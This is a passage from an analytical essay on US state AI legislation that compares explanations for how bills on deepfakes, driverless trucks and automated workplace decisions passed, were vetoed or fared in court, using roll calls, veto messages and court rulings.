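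Minnesota's ban also lets state officials fine technology companies that enable people to create the images, according to MPR News's *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). Hayden notes that a few states had already gone beyond punishing individuals and created criminal penalties for websites that host sexual deepfakes. The subject view implies that regulating companies should have divided Minnesota's legislators, but company duties do not always have that effect. Minnesota's duty was narrow, since it required companies to prevent one kind of image that almost nobody defends and set no general duty to assess or reduce risk. The vote is still consistent with the view if the breadth of a duty matters more than who bears it.

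Election bills met more resistance. The votes in the table come from four bill-tracking pages: FastDemocracy's *HB 154* (2024), LegiScan's *LA SB97* (2024), LegiScan's *LA HB459* (2026) and LegiPlex (2025).

| State and year | Bill | House | Senate | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana, 2024 | HB 154, a ban on deceptive deepfakes of candidates | 77–22 | 35–2 | Vetoed | FastDemocracy |
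| Louisiana, 2024 | SB 97, a disclosure rule | 78–21 | 37–0 | Vetoed | LegiScan |
| Virginia, 2025 | SB 775, a disclosure rule | 71–25 | 22–18 | Vetoed | LegiPlex |
| Louisiana, 2026 | HB 459, a disclosure rule | 83–9 | 37–0 | Signed | LegiScan |

Louisiana's coalition was cross-party. Democrats held 32 of the 105 House seats in 2024, so at least 45 of the 77 votes for HB 154 came from Republicans.

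Virginia's vote was much closer to a party split, at least in the Senate. Democrats held 21 of its 40 seats. If they all voted yes, one of the 19 Republicans did too, and the gap between the parties was about 95 points. The bill had passed its first Senate committee by 8 votes to 7, according to VPAP's *SB775* (2025). In the House, where Democrats held 51 of 100 seats, at least 20 Republicans voted for the same text. The bill's subject cannot explain why House Republicans were so much more willing to support it than Senate Republicans.

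Public Citizen says election deepfake bills had bipartisan support in every state that passed them, though "bipartisan" could mean as little as one vote from the other party.

Many election bills never get that far. Such bills died in Democratic-led Connecticut in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and in Republican-led Oklahoma in 2024 and 2026. Louisiana's successful bill first passed the House by only 67–34. The Senate then amended it, the House rejected the changes 95–0, and a conference committee wrote the version in the table. Its sponsor, Representative Mandie Landry, a New Orleans Democrat, told the Louisiana Radio Network (2026) that many colleagues had hesitated over how far to go.

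### Vetoes in Louisiana, Virginia and Arizona

Louisiana's Republican governor, Jeff Landry, vetoed both of the state's 2024 election bills, in letters dated June 20. HB 154 would have applied to anyone who knowingly distributed a realistic fake of a candidate to deceive voters or injure the candidate's reputation. The penalties would have been fines of up to $10,000 for each violation and up to two years in prison. The bill would have exempted satire only if the material made clear that it was not real.

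Landry objected that the bill raised "serious First Amendment concerns" about free speech and that the law on the question was "far from settled." In his message, reproduced in the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest HB 154* (2024), he called for more study before the state regulated. He pointed out that the bill's author had voted for a resolution saying the legislature needed more information about AI, and he cited a new task force in Congress.

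Louisiana's governor gave much the same reasons for vetoing SB 97, even though that bill only required disclosure (Louisiana Office of the Governor, 2024). The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, counted 17 states with election deepfake laws at the time and noted that most required only disclosure.

Two years later, he signed HB 459. According to the law firm Phelps Dunbar, it requires political advertisements to disclose that they contain images, audio or video materially altered with AI. That is closer to the disclosure bill he had vetoed than to the ban, so softer drafting does not explain his change of mind. Legal developments do not explain it either, since federal judges had by then struck down election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii. AI attack ads appeared in the state's Republican primary for the US Senate, but Mandie Landry said the bill had passed before many of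 them ran. Governor Landry's constitutional objection was probably never absolute. He had asked in 2024 for time to study the issue, and by 2026 he had had two years to do so.

Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed SB 775 and its House companion, HB 2479, in March 2025. The bills required a conspicuous statement on campaign communications containing synthetic media, with a civil penalty of up to $25,000, according to VPAP's *HB2479* (2025). Both chambers let the vetoes stand.

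Opponents had lobbied Youngkin on free-speech grounds. The R Street Institute, a think tank, opposed the bill in a letter a month before the veto (McIsaac, 2025, *R Street Institute Letter to Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin*). The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, also urged a veto. In *Victory in Virginia! Gov. Youngkin defends free speech by vetoing bill*, it argued that the rules could cover a cropped photo in a shopkeeper's newspaper ad about the mayor, and that a compulsory disclaimer might lead voters to disbelieve an accurate ad.

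At about the same time, Youngkin signed a bill extending slander and libel law to synthetic content, as *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another* (2025) reports. He was willing to act against harmful fakes when the remedy was long established in the courts.

In June 2026 Arizona's Democratic governor, Katie Hobbs, vetoed HB 2133, known as the Protect Act, which the Republican legislature had passed. The bill included new consent rules for adult content online and provisions against AI-generated intimate images made without consent, according to *Arizona Governor Vetoes the State's 'Protect Act'* (McGrady, 2026), an article in the adult-industry trade publication AVN.

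Hobbs wrote that her office had looked for ways to protect victims "without shielding politicians from criticism." During the debate, the sponsor, Representative Nick Kupper, had mentioned a *South Park* episode that used AI to show President Trump naked. Hobbs also pointed to the federal Take It Down Act, which already covers intimate images published without consent. A Democrat's veto of a Republican bill also fits the party view, but her stated reason was political satire, which is also an issue with the election bills.

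Vetoes of election deepfake bills are rare. Public Citizen lists about 40 enacted bills and four vetoed ones up to June 2026. The four vetoed bills came from Louisiana and Virginia, and two of them were identical.

### Election deepfake laws in court

California enacted three election deepfake laws in September 2024, and a federal judge has since struck down two of them. One, AB 2839, banned a broad range of deceptive election content and let any recipient sue for damages. Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr. Reagan," challenged it, as did the satirical website The Babylon Bee. That October, Judge John Mendez called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel" (Associated Press, 2024) and blocked most of it.

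He struck down the whole law the following year in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He found it too vague to obey, partly because California could not say whether Kohls's own video violated it, according to a case history by HLLI, the legal group that represents Kohls.

The other law, AB 2655, required social media platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. Musk's X Corp. joined the challenge, and Mendez ruled against the state in August 2025, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Here he held that the state law was preempted by Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. California appealed in September 2025, and in July 2026 the case was still before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

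Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026, although it had looked safer because it allowed deepfakes of candidates that carried a disclaimer. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes her reasoning at length in *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026).

Park first noted that the law restricted speech because of its content. Courts allow that for a few traditional categories, such as defamation and fraud, but those typically require actual harm, while Hawaii's law punished reckless disregard of a risk to a candidate's reputation or prospects. The state therefore had to satisfy strict scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest and to restrict no more speech than necessary. Park found that Hawaii could instead answer false videos with accurate information, teach voters to spot fakes, or use its existing laws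 on defamation and election fraud. She also found the law so vague that officials could enforce it selectively against views they disliked.

Her order permanently bars enforcement, according to Calvert's *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (2026). In September 2026 another federal judge, Susan Watters, found that Montana's 2025 law violates the First Amendment and ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking it, according to Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. Judges have now ruled against the laws of one Republican-led state and two Democratic-led ones.

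Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes, one of the strictest, remains in force, but the courts have not yet settled whether it is constitutional. The law makes it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days of an election in order to hurt a candidate or influence the result. In February 2026, a federal appeals court refused to suspend the law because the challenger, a Republican state representative, had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). In a separate case, a judge rejected X Corp.'s claim that Section 230 overrides the law but did not decide the company's First Amendment claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

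The same state's nudification ban has had a similar start. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect. Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend it on July 31 and again on September 4. One of his reasons was that xAI had delayed for nearly three months, which he thought inconsistent with a real fear of irreparable harm. He also found that the public interest favored the state "steeply," and noted that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images. The case continues.

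### Whether free speech explains the difference

Free-speech law explains well why judges strike down election deepfake laws. A fake video of a candidate does harm by persuading voters, and courts generally expect the other side to answer false political speech with more speech. More speech doesn't help a woman whose fake nude is circulating, because the image humiliates her even if everyone knows it is fake. Her injury is also personal and immediate, whereas Hawaii's law rested on a risk to an election. Courts have long held that the First Amendment doesn't protect obscenity or child pornography, which gives states a firmer legal basis for many of their laws on sexual images.

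Laws against sexual deepfakes are not all equally secure in court. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down parts of a federal ban on virtual child pornography that could cover images made without a real child. State laws that cover wholly invented images may face the same objection unless they are limited to obscene material. Courts have refused to suspend Minnesota's bans on nudification and election deepfakes, but they have not upheld either ban. They refused in the nudification case partly because xAI asked too late. The evidence that judges will uphold laws on sexual deepfakes is therefore weaker than the evidence that they will strike down laws on election deepfakes.

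Free speech concerns explain the vetoes less completely. Landry and Hobbs both cited them, and Youngkin's allies pressed them on him. But the Republican governors of Alabama, Florida and Mississippi, who work under the same First Amendment, let election deepfake bills become law in 2024. Landry himself approved a disclosure rule after vetoing one. Constitutional doubts give governors a respectable reason to veto an election bill but do not compel them to.

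Election bills also started with less support than sexual-image bills, which have near-unanimous backing. The Louisiana Senate voted 37–0, but about a fifth of the House members who voted opposed each of the 2024 bills, and Virginia's Senate was almost evenly split. Some of those no votes probably reflected the same worries about free speech. The opposition was also better organized. FIRE, the R Street Institute and conservative legal groups fought election laws, while the main company to fight Minnesota's nudification ban waited until the ban had passed.

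A large majority does little to protect a law in court. When Park applied strict scrutiny, she asked whether Hawaii had less restrictive options, which did not depend on how many legislators had voted for the law. Frank noted that Minnesota had passed its nudification ban "democratically and nearly unanimously," but he was weighing the public interest in a temporary order, where a lopsided vote matters more than in a final constitutional ruling.

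The subject view therefore works best when it defines subjects narrowly. "Deepfakes" is too broad a category to predict much, but "sexual images of real people" predicts passage very well, and "false depictions of candidates" predicts disputes. However, someone can always redraw a category after seeing the result. Arizona's Protect Act, for example, was partly about sexual images, but Hobbs's reason for vetoing it would put it with the bills about political speech.

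## The view that unions and companies decide: driverless vehicles

A third view is that the balance between companies and unions decides which AI bills become law, and that party matters only because each party has its own allies among them. Bills that threaten a company's revenue or union members' jobs usually draw lobbyists from the start, whereas Minnesota's nudification ban met little organized opposition until it had passed.

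On this view, legislators hear most from those with the most at stake. If a rule costs ten companies a great deal and benefits each member of the public a little, the companies will hire lobbyists and most of the public will never hear of the bill. If the view is right, legislators and governors will side with whichever group is stronger in their state, even when their party usually leans the other way.

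Driverless trucks are a good test of this view because unions and companies are both well organized, and companies would gain largely at drivers' expense. A company that removes a driver saves much of the labor cost, and the driver loses a job. Labor makes up roughly 40 percent of the cost of trucking, according to research cited in a California Assembly committee's analysis of a 2023 bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 316* (2023).

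States have also legislated on driverless vehicles for longer than on most uses of AI. Nevada became the first state to authorize them in 2011, as Parinandi and colleagues note. The recent fights are over bills that would require a safety operator in heavy vehicles and bills that would let vehicles run with nobody aboard.

### What each side wants

The Teamsters, a union whose members include truck drivers, have campaigned in several states to keep a person in the cab. In California, the committee's analysis of AB 316 lists 16 supporters of a rule requiring a human safety operator, not counting duplicates. Nearly all are unions, including those of bus drivers, machinists and firefighters. The exceptions include the League of California Cities and a motorcyclists' group.

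The same analysis lists 44 opponents. They include companies developing driverless vehicles, such as Aurora, Kodiak Robotics and Waymo, and freight businesses such as Uber Freight. Chambers of commerce, a flour and feed miller and a hardware retailers' association are also on the list.

The two sides' estimates of the effect on jobs differ widely. Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher, head of the California Labor Federation, said that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state (Fortune, 2023). A 2022 study from the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association that opposed AB 316, predicted 2,400 new jobs and at least $6.5 billion in added output for California. But it estimated that driverless trucks could eventually replace about 461,000 long-distance drivers, presumably across the whole country. The study predicted that those drivers would move to shorter routes,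 which assumes that companies will not automate those too.

Both sides also make safety arguments. The labor federation warned that an 80,000-pound truck braking suddenly on a freeway could cause a mass-casualty crash, and argued that a person aboard could take over if the system failed or someone hacked it. Opponents reply that computers avoid many human errors. The Reason Foundation's *Colorado House Bill 26-1286 would effectively ban driverless commercial trucks* (2026) cites a study in which Waymo's system had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Waymo's record comes from cars, so it is weak evidence about heavy trucks.

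Test driving cannot quickly show whether driverless vehicles are safer than human drivers. By the California committee's figures, US crashes kill about one person for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would therefore cause an average of 0.01 deaths in a million miles of testing, so a million miles without a death would be almost no evidence that a fleet was safer. Legislators have to decide on incomplete evidence, under pressure from both sides.

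### California's bills of 2023 and 2024

Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, a Democrat, wrote AB 316 in 2023. It would have required a trained safety operator aboard any autonomous vehicle of 10,001 pounds or more on public roads. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) would have had to report on the technology by 2029 or five years after testing began, whichever was later. The DMV could have allowed driverless operation no sooner than a year after a legislative hearing on that report, and only if the legislature and governor expressly authorized it.

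At the time, the DMV's own rules already excluded vehicles of that weight, but it was considering whether to admit them. The bill was therefore partly about who would make that decision. The committee's analysts were skeptical of the department. They noted that it had never suspended a permit because of how vehicles performed, even though driverless cars had blocked San Francisco streets for hours and one had briefly driven away from a police stop. (That October, after the fight over AB 316 had ended, the DMV suspended the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise.)

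Legislators from both parties backed the bill. Nine Democrats and three Republicans voted for it in its first committee, and nobody voted against it, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call*. It then passed the Assembly 69–4 and the Senate 36–2 (LegiScan, *Votes*, 2023). Democrats held 62 Assembly seats and 32 Senate seats, so at least seven Assembly Republicans and at least four of the eight Senate Republicans voted for it.

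The Teamsters sent a convoy of trucks from Los Angeles to Sacramento to urge Governor Newsom to sign AB 316, 404 Media reported. He vetoed it on September 22, 2023. In his *AB 316 Veto Message* (2023), Newsom called the bill "unnecessary" because a 2012 law already let the DMV regulate autonomous vehicles, and the department was preparing new rules. He also directed the state's labor agency to study how to soften the effect on jobs. According to StateScoop, the veto was no surprise because one of Newsom's top business officials had publicly opposed the bill.

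Newsom did accept some of what unions wanted on automation. Two weeks later, a bill on driverless transit vehicles became law, as LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2023) records. As the Assembly committee described it that spring, the bill required transit districts to give written notice to the unions of affected workers. The bill left companies free to develop the vehicles, which probably made it easier to accept than a bill that kept a driver in every truck.

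In 2024 Aguiar-Curry tried again with AB 2286. The Senate passed it 31–3, and the Assembly approved the final version 70–1, according to FastDemocracy's *Vehicles* (2024). The page doesn't list Assembly members' parties, but matching their names to parties gives 58 Democrats and 12 Republicans in favor. With only one vote against, support among those voting differed between the parties by at most eight percentage points.

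Newsom vetoed AB 2286 on September 27. The *AB 2286 Veto Message* (2024) put more emphasis on competition with other places. Newsom wrote that 35 jurisdictions had authorized testing of heavy autonomous vehicles and that California was the only state to actively prohibit them. The DMV had by then published draft rules that would have limited heavy vehicles to roads with speed limits of at least 50 miles per hour and barred them from carrying passengers or hazardous materials. Newsom also wrote that his office had proposed several rounds of amendments, which the bill's backers did not accept.

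The same day, Newsom vetoed AB 3061, which covered the reporting of incidents involving autonomous vehicles. It had passed the Assembly 65–4 and the Senate 31–7, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024). The bill did not require human drivers, so jobs cannot be the only reason for the split between Newsom and the legislature. Another bill, to give local governments a say over driverless services, passed the Senate 26–9 but stalled in the Assembly after its author canceled a hearing, according to LegiScan's *Votes* (2024).

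### How heavy driverless trucks reached California anyway

Aguiar-Curry's next bill, AB 33, would have required a human operator in any autonomous vehicle delivering commercial goods directly to a home or business, according to a Teamsters (2025) release urging senators to pass it. Two of the bill's six sponsors were Republicans. The Assembly passed it 57–7 on May 29, 2025, with 15 members not voting. In a California State Assembly (2025) release, Aguiar-Curry called it an opportunity to improve the technology "while protecting public safety and workers' livelihoods."

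Support looked more partisan in the Senate. The bill passed two committees by 10–3 and 5–2, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 33* (2025). Democrats cast all the yes votes and Republicans all the no votes. On September 9, Senator Lena Gonzalez had the bill moved to the inactive file, where bills wait without a vote, according to LegiScan's *CA AB33* (2025). She had presented AB 316 on the Senate floor two years earlier, so the bill's supporters probably shelved it for tactical reasons. They may have lacked votes or expected a third veto.

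The DMV then finished its rules and, on April 28, 2026, lifted the ban on vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Before applying to operate commercially, a manufacturer must test a heavy vehicle for 500,000 miles with a safety driver, then for another 500,000 miles without one. It must also submit a "safety case," a structured argument, with evidence, that its vehicles and operations are safe.

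The rules tighten oversight of lighter vehicles too. Police can issue a notice to a manufacturer when its vehicle breaks a traffic law, companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local officials can order vehicles out of an emergency zone within two minutes. These provisions address many of the problems San Francisco reported. Robotaxi companies must still meet the state utilities commission's separate requirements, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes.

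Driverless-truck companies lost the floor votes on all three safety-operator bills and still gained access to California's roads. The view that organized interests decide can explain this if unions are stronger in the legislature and companies are stronger with the governor and his agencies. That is plausible, because union members live and vote in every district, while a governor is more likely than a legislator to take the blame if a growing industry goes elsewhere. But it means there is no single balance of interests, and an observer who measured each side's strength by votes in the legislature would have predicted the wrong outcome.

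### Colorado's bills of 2025 and 2026

Colorado repeated the pattern almost exactly. HB25-1122 would have required a person with a commercial driver's license to be aboard an autonomous commercial vehicle and ready to intervene. Fines would have started at $1,000 and doubled with each further offense, reaching $512,000 for the tenth. The bill passed the House 55–9 and the Senate 27–8, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it on May 29, 2025, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Motor Vehicle* (2025).

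The bill had two Democratic and two Republican main sponsors, according to Safety+Health's *Colorado governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks* (2025). Democrats held 43 of the 65 House seats, so at least 12 House Republicans voted for it. Its narrowest vote was 5–4 in a Senate committee, where all three Republicans and one Democrat voted no, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2025).

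A captain from the Colorado State Patrol testified against the bill, as did the driverless-truck developer Einride, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB25-1122* (2025). The patrol's opposition makes it harder to describe the veto as simply a win for industry, though the patrol is part of Polis's administration and may have been presenting his position.

Polis, a Democrat, wrote that the bill could "undermine innovation of future technologies that could increase road safety" and pointed to a state task force that already evaluated autonomous vehicles. He also said no other state had such a mandate, according to The Sum & Substance's *As autonomous vehicles proliferate, Colorado officials debate the need for more regulation*. Kentucky, however, then had a temporary mandate for its heaviest trucks.

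In 2026 the sponsors tried a softer bill, HB26-1286, which would have expired in September 2031 after the chief of the state patrol had studied its effects. The House passed it 59–4 and the Senate 27–8, and Polis vetoed it on May 28, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026). At least 16 of the 22 House Republicans voted yes. Like the 2025 bill, it passed the Senate in the last days of the session, too late for an override.

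The veto was consistent with Governor Polis's wider record. He sided with the technology industry in at least five of his 12 vetoes that year, according to Axios' *Colorado Gov. Jared Polis vetoes bills to regulate tech industry* (2026). He said the truck bill would have kept Colorado from "being on the cutting edge of innovation." He also argued that it would make roads less safe by delaying technology that could prevent crashes, The Colorado Sun (2026) reported.

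### Kentucky's bills of 2023 and 2024

In Kentucky, by contrast, Governor Andy Beshear, a Democrat, twice vetoed bills from the Republican-controlled legislature that would have allowed fully autonomous vehicles on public roads.

The first bill, HB 135, passed the Senate 21–16 and then the House 59–40 on March 30, 2023, according to the Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 135* (2023). Beshear vetoed it on April 10. Lawmakers could not override him because the session had ended on March 30, WDRB (2024) reported.

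In 2024 Kentucky lawmakers passed a new bill, HB 7, early enough to leave time for an override. Its sponsors made a concession by requiring a human driver in autonomous vehicles over 62,000 pounds until July 31, 2026. The bill passed the House 61–31 on February 15 and the Senate 20–18 on March 28, according to the Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 7* (2024). Beshear vetoed it on April 5. A week later the House overrode him 58–40 and the Senate 21–15, one vote more than the 20 the Senate needed.

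The Teamsters had fought Kentucky's driverless vehicle bill and asked workers to tell lawmakers to let the veto stand. Autobody News' *Kentucky Vetoes Driverless Vehicle Bill Amid Safety Concerns* reported that a union official told lawmakers to listen to constituents, "not lobbyists." Some Republicans joined the Democrats because they feared job losses, according to Louisville Public Media (2024).

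The roll calls support that account. In the Senate, 21 Republicans voted for the override, while eight Republicans and all seven Democrats voted against it, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024). The House result was similar, based on the names published by the Kentucky General Assembly (2024). All 58 yes votes came from Republicans, while 20 Democrats and 20 Republicans voted no. Since no Democrat voted yes and 74 percent of the voting Republicans did, the party gap was −74 points.

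More Republicans were uneasy about the bill than the final votes suggest. A Senate amendment to raise the insurance requirement for each vehicle from $1 million to $5 million failed on a 19–19 tie, with 12 Republicans in favor. The previous year's bill had required $5 million, so the new bill's sponsors had lowered the insurance requirement while adding the temporary rule on drivers.

That rule expired on schedule in the summer of 2026. From August 1, the law also required a driver only in the lead truck of a platoon, a group of trucks that travel close together under linked electronic control.

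### Democratic governors on opposite sides

| Bill | What it would do | House or Assembly | Senate | Veto | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | Require a safety operator | 69–4 | 36–2 | September 22, 2023 | LegiScan; Newsom |
| California AB 2286 | Require a safety operator | 70–1 | 31–3 | September 27, 2024 | FastDemocracy |
| Colorado HB25-1122 | Require a safety operator | 55–9 | 27–8 | May 29, 2025 | Colorado General Assembly |
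| Colorado HB26-1286 | Require a safety operator | 59–4 | 27–8 | May 28, 2026 | Colorado General Assembly |
| Kentucky HB 135 | Permit driverless vehicles | 59–40 | 21–16 | April 10, 2023 | Kentucky General Assembly |
| Kentucky HB 7 | Permit driverless vehicles | 61–31 | 20–18 | April 5, 2024 (overridden April 12) | Kentucky General Assembly |

All three governors were Democrats. Newsom and Polis vetoed bills that the Teamsters wanted, and Beshear vetoed bills that the Teamsters opposed. The governors' party therefore cannot explain why some of these vetoes went against the union and others went in its favor.

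Party better explains the vote in Kentucky's legislature, where every Democrat who voted on the override opposed driverless trucks. But most of the Republicans who voted in Colorado's House and California's Assembly backed safety operators, while most in Kentucky voted to phase them out. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that such divisions arise partly because the Republican Party, which has traditionally resisted regulation, has also begun to present itself as a party of the working class and to criticize large companies. A bill that sets truck drivers against technology firms therefore gives Republican legislators reasons to vote either way.

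These results fit the interest-group view better than the party view, because the dispute was about jobs and business in every state and legislators crossed party lines over it. The interest-group view explains the governors' vetoes less well. Unions represent a larger share of workers in California than in Kentucky, yet the California governor vetoed the unions' bills and the Kentucky governor vetoed the companies'. Especially strong technology companies could explain the California vetoes, but that explanation is circular unless their strength is measured before the decision rather than inferred from which side won.

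The governors may also have vetoed the bills to keep control over regulation. Newsom and Polis both objected that a state body was already doing the job, and each bill would have taken a decision away from that body. This motive does not explain Beshear's vetoes, because Kentucky's bills would have made his own Transportation Cabinet the only agency in charge of autonomous vehicles.

Kentucky's Republicans had more than enough members to override Beshear's vetoes, and they usually did, Government Technology notes. He could side with the Teamsters knowing that a veto might only delay the trucks. A veto by Newsom or Polis was likely to be final, which made it more valuable to the companies.

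Organized groups can also win before legislators vote. In January 2026, Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxis in New York State outside New York City, and taxi drivers' groups opposed the plan. She withdrew it in February for lack of support in the legislature. A count of vetoes would not include this win for the side that wanted human drivers.

### What lobbying records can and cannot establish

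Disclosed lists of supporters and opponents are a poor guide to which side wins. AB 316 had almost three times as many registered opponents as supporters, yet it passed the Assembly with four votes against. Each organization on a list counts once, whether it is a hardware store or a statewide labor federation.

Spending reports seem to offer a better measure, but they also have gaps. California requires organizations that employ lobbyists to report each quarter how much they spent and which bills they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each bill. If a trade association reports $300,000 and lists ten bills, it could have spent a few hundred dollars on driverless trucks or nearly the whole amount. The problem is worst for broad groups such as chambers of commerce, which lobby on many subjects.

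Even an exact spending figure for each bill would not show what the money achieved, because groups choose where to spend it. Suppose eight governors each face a decision that matters to the companies. Four already agree with the companies, which spend nothing in those states and win all four decisions. The other four are undecided, so the companies spend $1 million in each of their states and win two. Comparing the eight states would show that the companies won 100 percent of decisions where they spent nothing and 50 percent where they spent money, although they may have won those two because of the spending.

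The timing of trade groups' letters is weak evidence for a similar reason. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) asked Polis on May 9 to veto Colorado's first bill, and he vetoed it 20 days later, but he was already known to be reluctant to regulate the technology industry. The following year, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (2026) made much the same case in a May 11 letter urging a Senate committee to reject the second bill. The committee passed it that day.

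Some influence also doesn't appear in spending data. A union can offer volunteers and endorsements at the next election, and legislators may share their voters' doubts. Autobody News cites a survey by the motoring group AAA in which more than 91 percent of US drivers were afraid of autonomous vehicles or unsure about them. Large legislative majorities for safety operators could reflect those doubts as much as pressure from the Teamsters.

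Comparing business groups' arguments with Newsom's veto messages gives better evidence of companies' influence, but it has limits too. Groups opposing AB 316 argued that a 2012 law had made the DMV responsible for regulating driverless vehicles and that the department had recently held a workshop on heavy vehicles. Newsom made both points in his veto message, but the companies may have either persuaded him or repeated what his administration was already saying. The amendments his office proposed to AB 2286 would be stronger evidence, because researchers could compare them with what companies had asked for, but his veto message for that bill does not describe them.

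## The view that the governor decides: automated hiring, firing and pay

Newsom and Polis vetoed safety-operator bills that most legislators in both parties had supported. A fourth view is that a governor's ideology, ambitions and ideas about the state's economy explain vetoes better than the legislature's vote does.

Governors have several reasons to judge a bill differently from the legislators who passed it. They take more of the blame if employers leave, and their agencies have to enforce the bill and, as employers, often have to obey it too. Some governors also hope to become president. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) quotes Newsom at a technology conference that September: "I want to maintain our dominance. I want to maintain our innovation." He added that he felt a responsibility to address some of the more extreme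 concerns about AI.

Like the interest-group view, the view that the governor decides is circular unless the evidence of the governor's position predates the decision. The best tests also involve a governor from the party that passed the bill, because the party view predicts that such a governor will sign it.

Bills on automated decision systems in the workplace provide several tests of the view that the governor decides the outcome. Democratic governors in California, Colorado and Connecticut blocked bills that Democratic legislators had written. Virginia is a weaker test because its governor and legislative majority belonged to different parties.

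### Virginia's veto and Illinois's signature

Virginia's HB 2094, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act, covered AI used for important decisions about employment, education, financial services, health care and legal services. Developers would have had to disclose the risks and limits of these systems and try to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Andrews's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill* reports that deployers, the companies that use the systems, would have needed either to have a risk management plan or to follow a framework with industry support. These requirements were lighter than those in Colorado's 2024 AI Act.

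The bill passed by two votes in the Senate and four in the House. Democrats held narrow majorities, and a party-line vote would have produced the same margins, 21–19 in the Senate and 51–47 in the House with two Republicans not voting, so the party gap was probably close to 100 points in both chambers. With every member present, an override would have required 27 senators and 67 delegates, six and 16 more than the Democrats had.

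Youngkin vetoed the bill in March 2025. He wrote that existing laws covered discrimination, privacy, data use and libel. He called the bill's framework too rigid for a fast-moving industry and said it would put an "especially onerous burden on smaller firms and startups" without large legal departments. He also pointed to the safeguards his administration had set up for the state government's use of AI.

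Some critics of the industry also welcomed the veto. The Electronic Privacy Information Center thought the bill had too many loopholes to protect people from discriminatory systems, and said it was "pleased to see it vetoed," Andrews reports. The bill's sponsors had weakened it enough to lose some likely allies, but they still had not won over the governor.

Youngkin could have sent HB 2094 back with amendments but rejected it outright, probably because he disliked the whole design and not just a few clauses. That fits his decision at about the same time to extend libel law to synthetic content, since in both cases he preferred established legal remedies to new duties for companies. That position is more specific than "Republicans oppose regulation," but party would also explain why a Republican governor vetoed a bill passed by Democrats alone.

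Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, succeeded Youngkin in January 2026. Democrats also controlled both chambers, so the most obvious obstacle to a bill like HB 2094 was gone. But the change of governor is not a clean test of the view that the governor decides, because if Spanberger signed such a bill, her party affiliation would explain the signature just as well as her personal views would.

Illinois took a narrower approach in HB 3773, which Governor J.B. Pritzker, a Democrat, signed in August 2024. The law amends the Illinois Human Rights Act, the state's main civil rights statute. From January 2026, employers may not use AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against a protected group in hiring, promotion, discipline or firing. They also may not use zip codes as a stand-in for protected groups, and must notify workers when they use AI for these decisions.

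HB 3773 requires no risk management plan and places no duties on the software's developers. It mostly extends an existing prohibition to AI, much as Youngkin's libel bill did. Pritzker and Youngkin were therefore deciding on very different bills, so Pritzker's signing of HB 3773 does not show that he would have signed HB 2094.

Pritzker accepted a notice requirement, while Newsom gave one as his first reason for vetoing a California bill the following year. Both governors were Democrats with Democratic legislatures, so party cannot explain the difference. But the California notice was much more detailed, which may have mattered as much as the governors' views.

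### California's first "No Robo Bosses" bill

Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, wrote SB 7, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, in 2025. Its sponsor was the California Federation of Labor Unions. (In California, a bill's "sponsor" is often the outside group that proposed it, and not a legislator.)

Unions argued that employers were letting software make decisions that people should make. They cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60 percent of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, such as raises and layoffs. A fifth of those managers, or 12 percent of all those surveyed, let AI decide without human input.

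The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of the bill that followed SB 7, describes a case from Los Angeles. A software developer named Diallo was eight months into a three-year contract when his building pass stopped working. Automated systems then locked him out of his accounts and ordered security staff to remove him. This happened because a manager who had been laid off had not renewed Diallo's contract in a new computer system. His managers took three weeks to find the cause, and Diallo lost three weeks' pay.

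SB 7 began as a much stronger bill than the one that reached Newsom. The Assembly removed its rules for software vendors, along with workers' rights to appeal a decision, correct errors in their data and sue, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7*. It also removed a ban on using these systems to predict workers' behavior. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), still required employers to tell workers about a right to correct their data, even though the bill no longer gave them that right.

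Newsom vetoed SB 7 on October 13, 2025. He wrote that he shared McNerney's concern about harm to workers, but he made three objections:

- The bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools."
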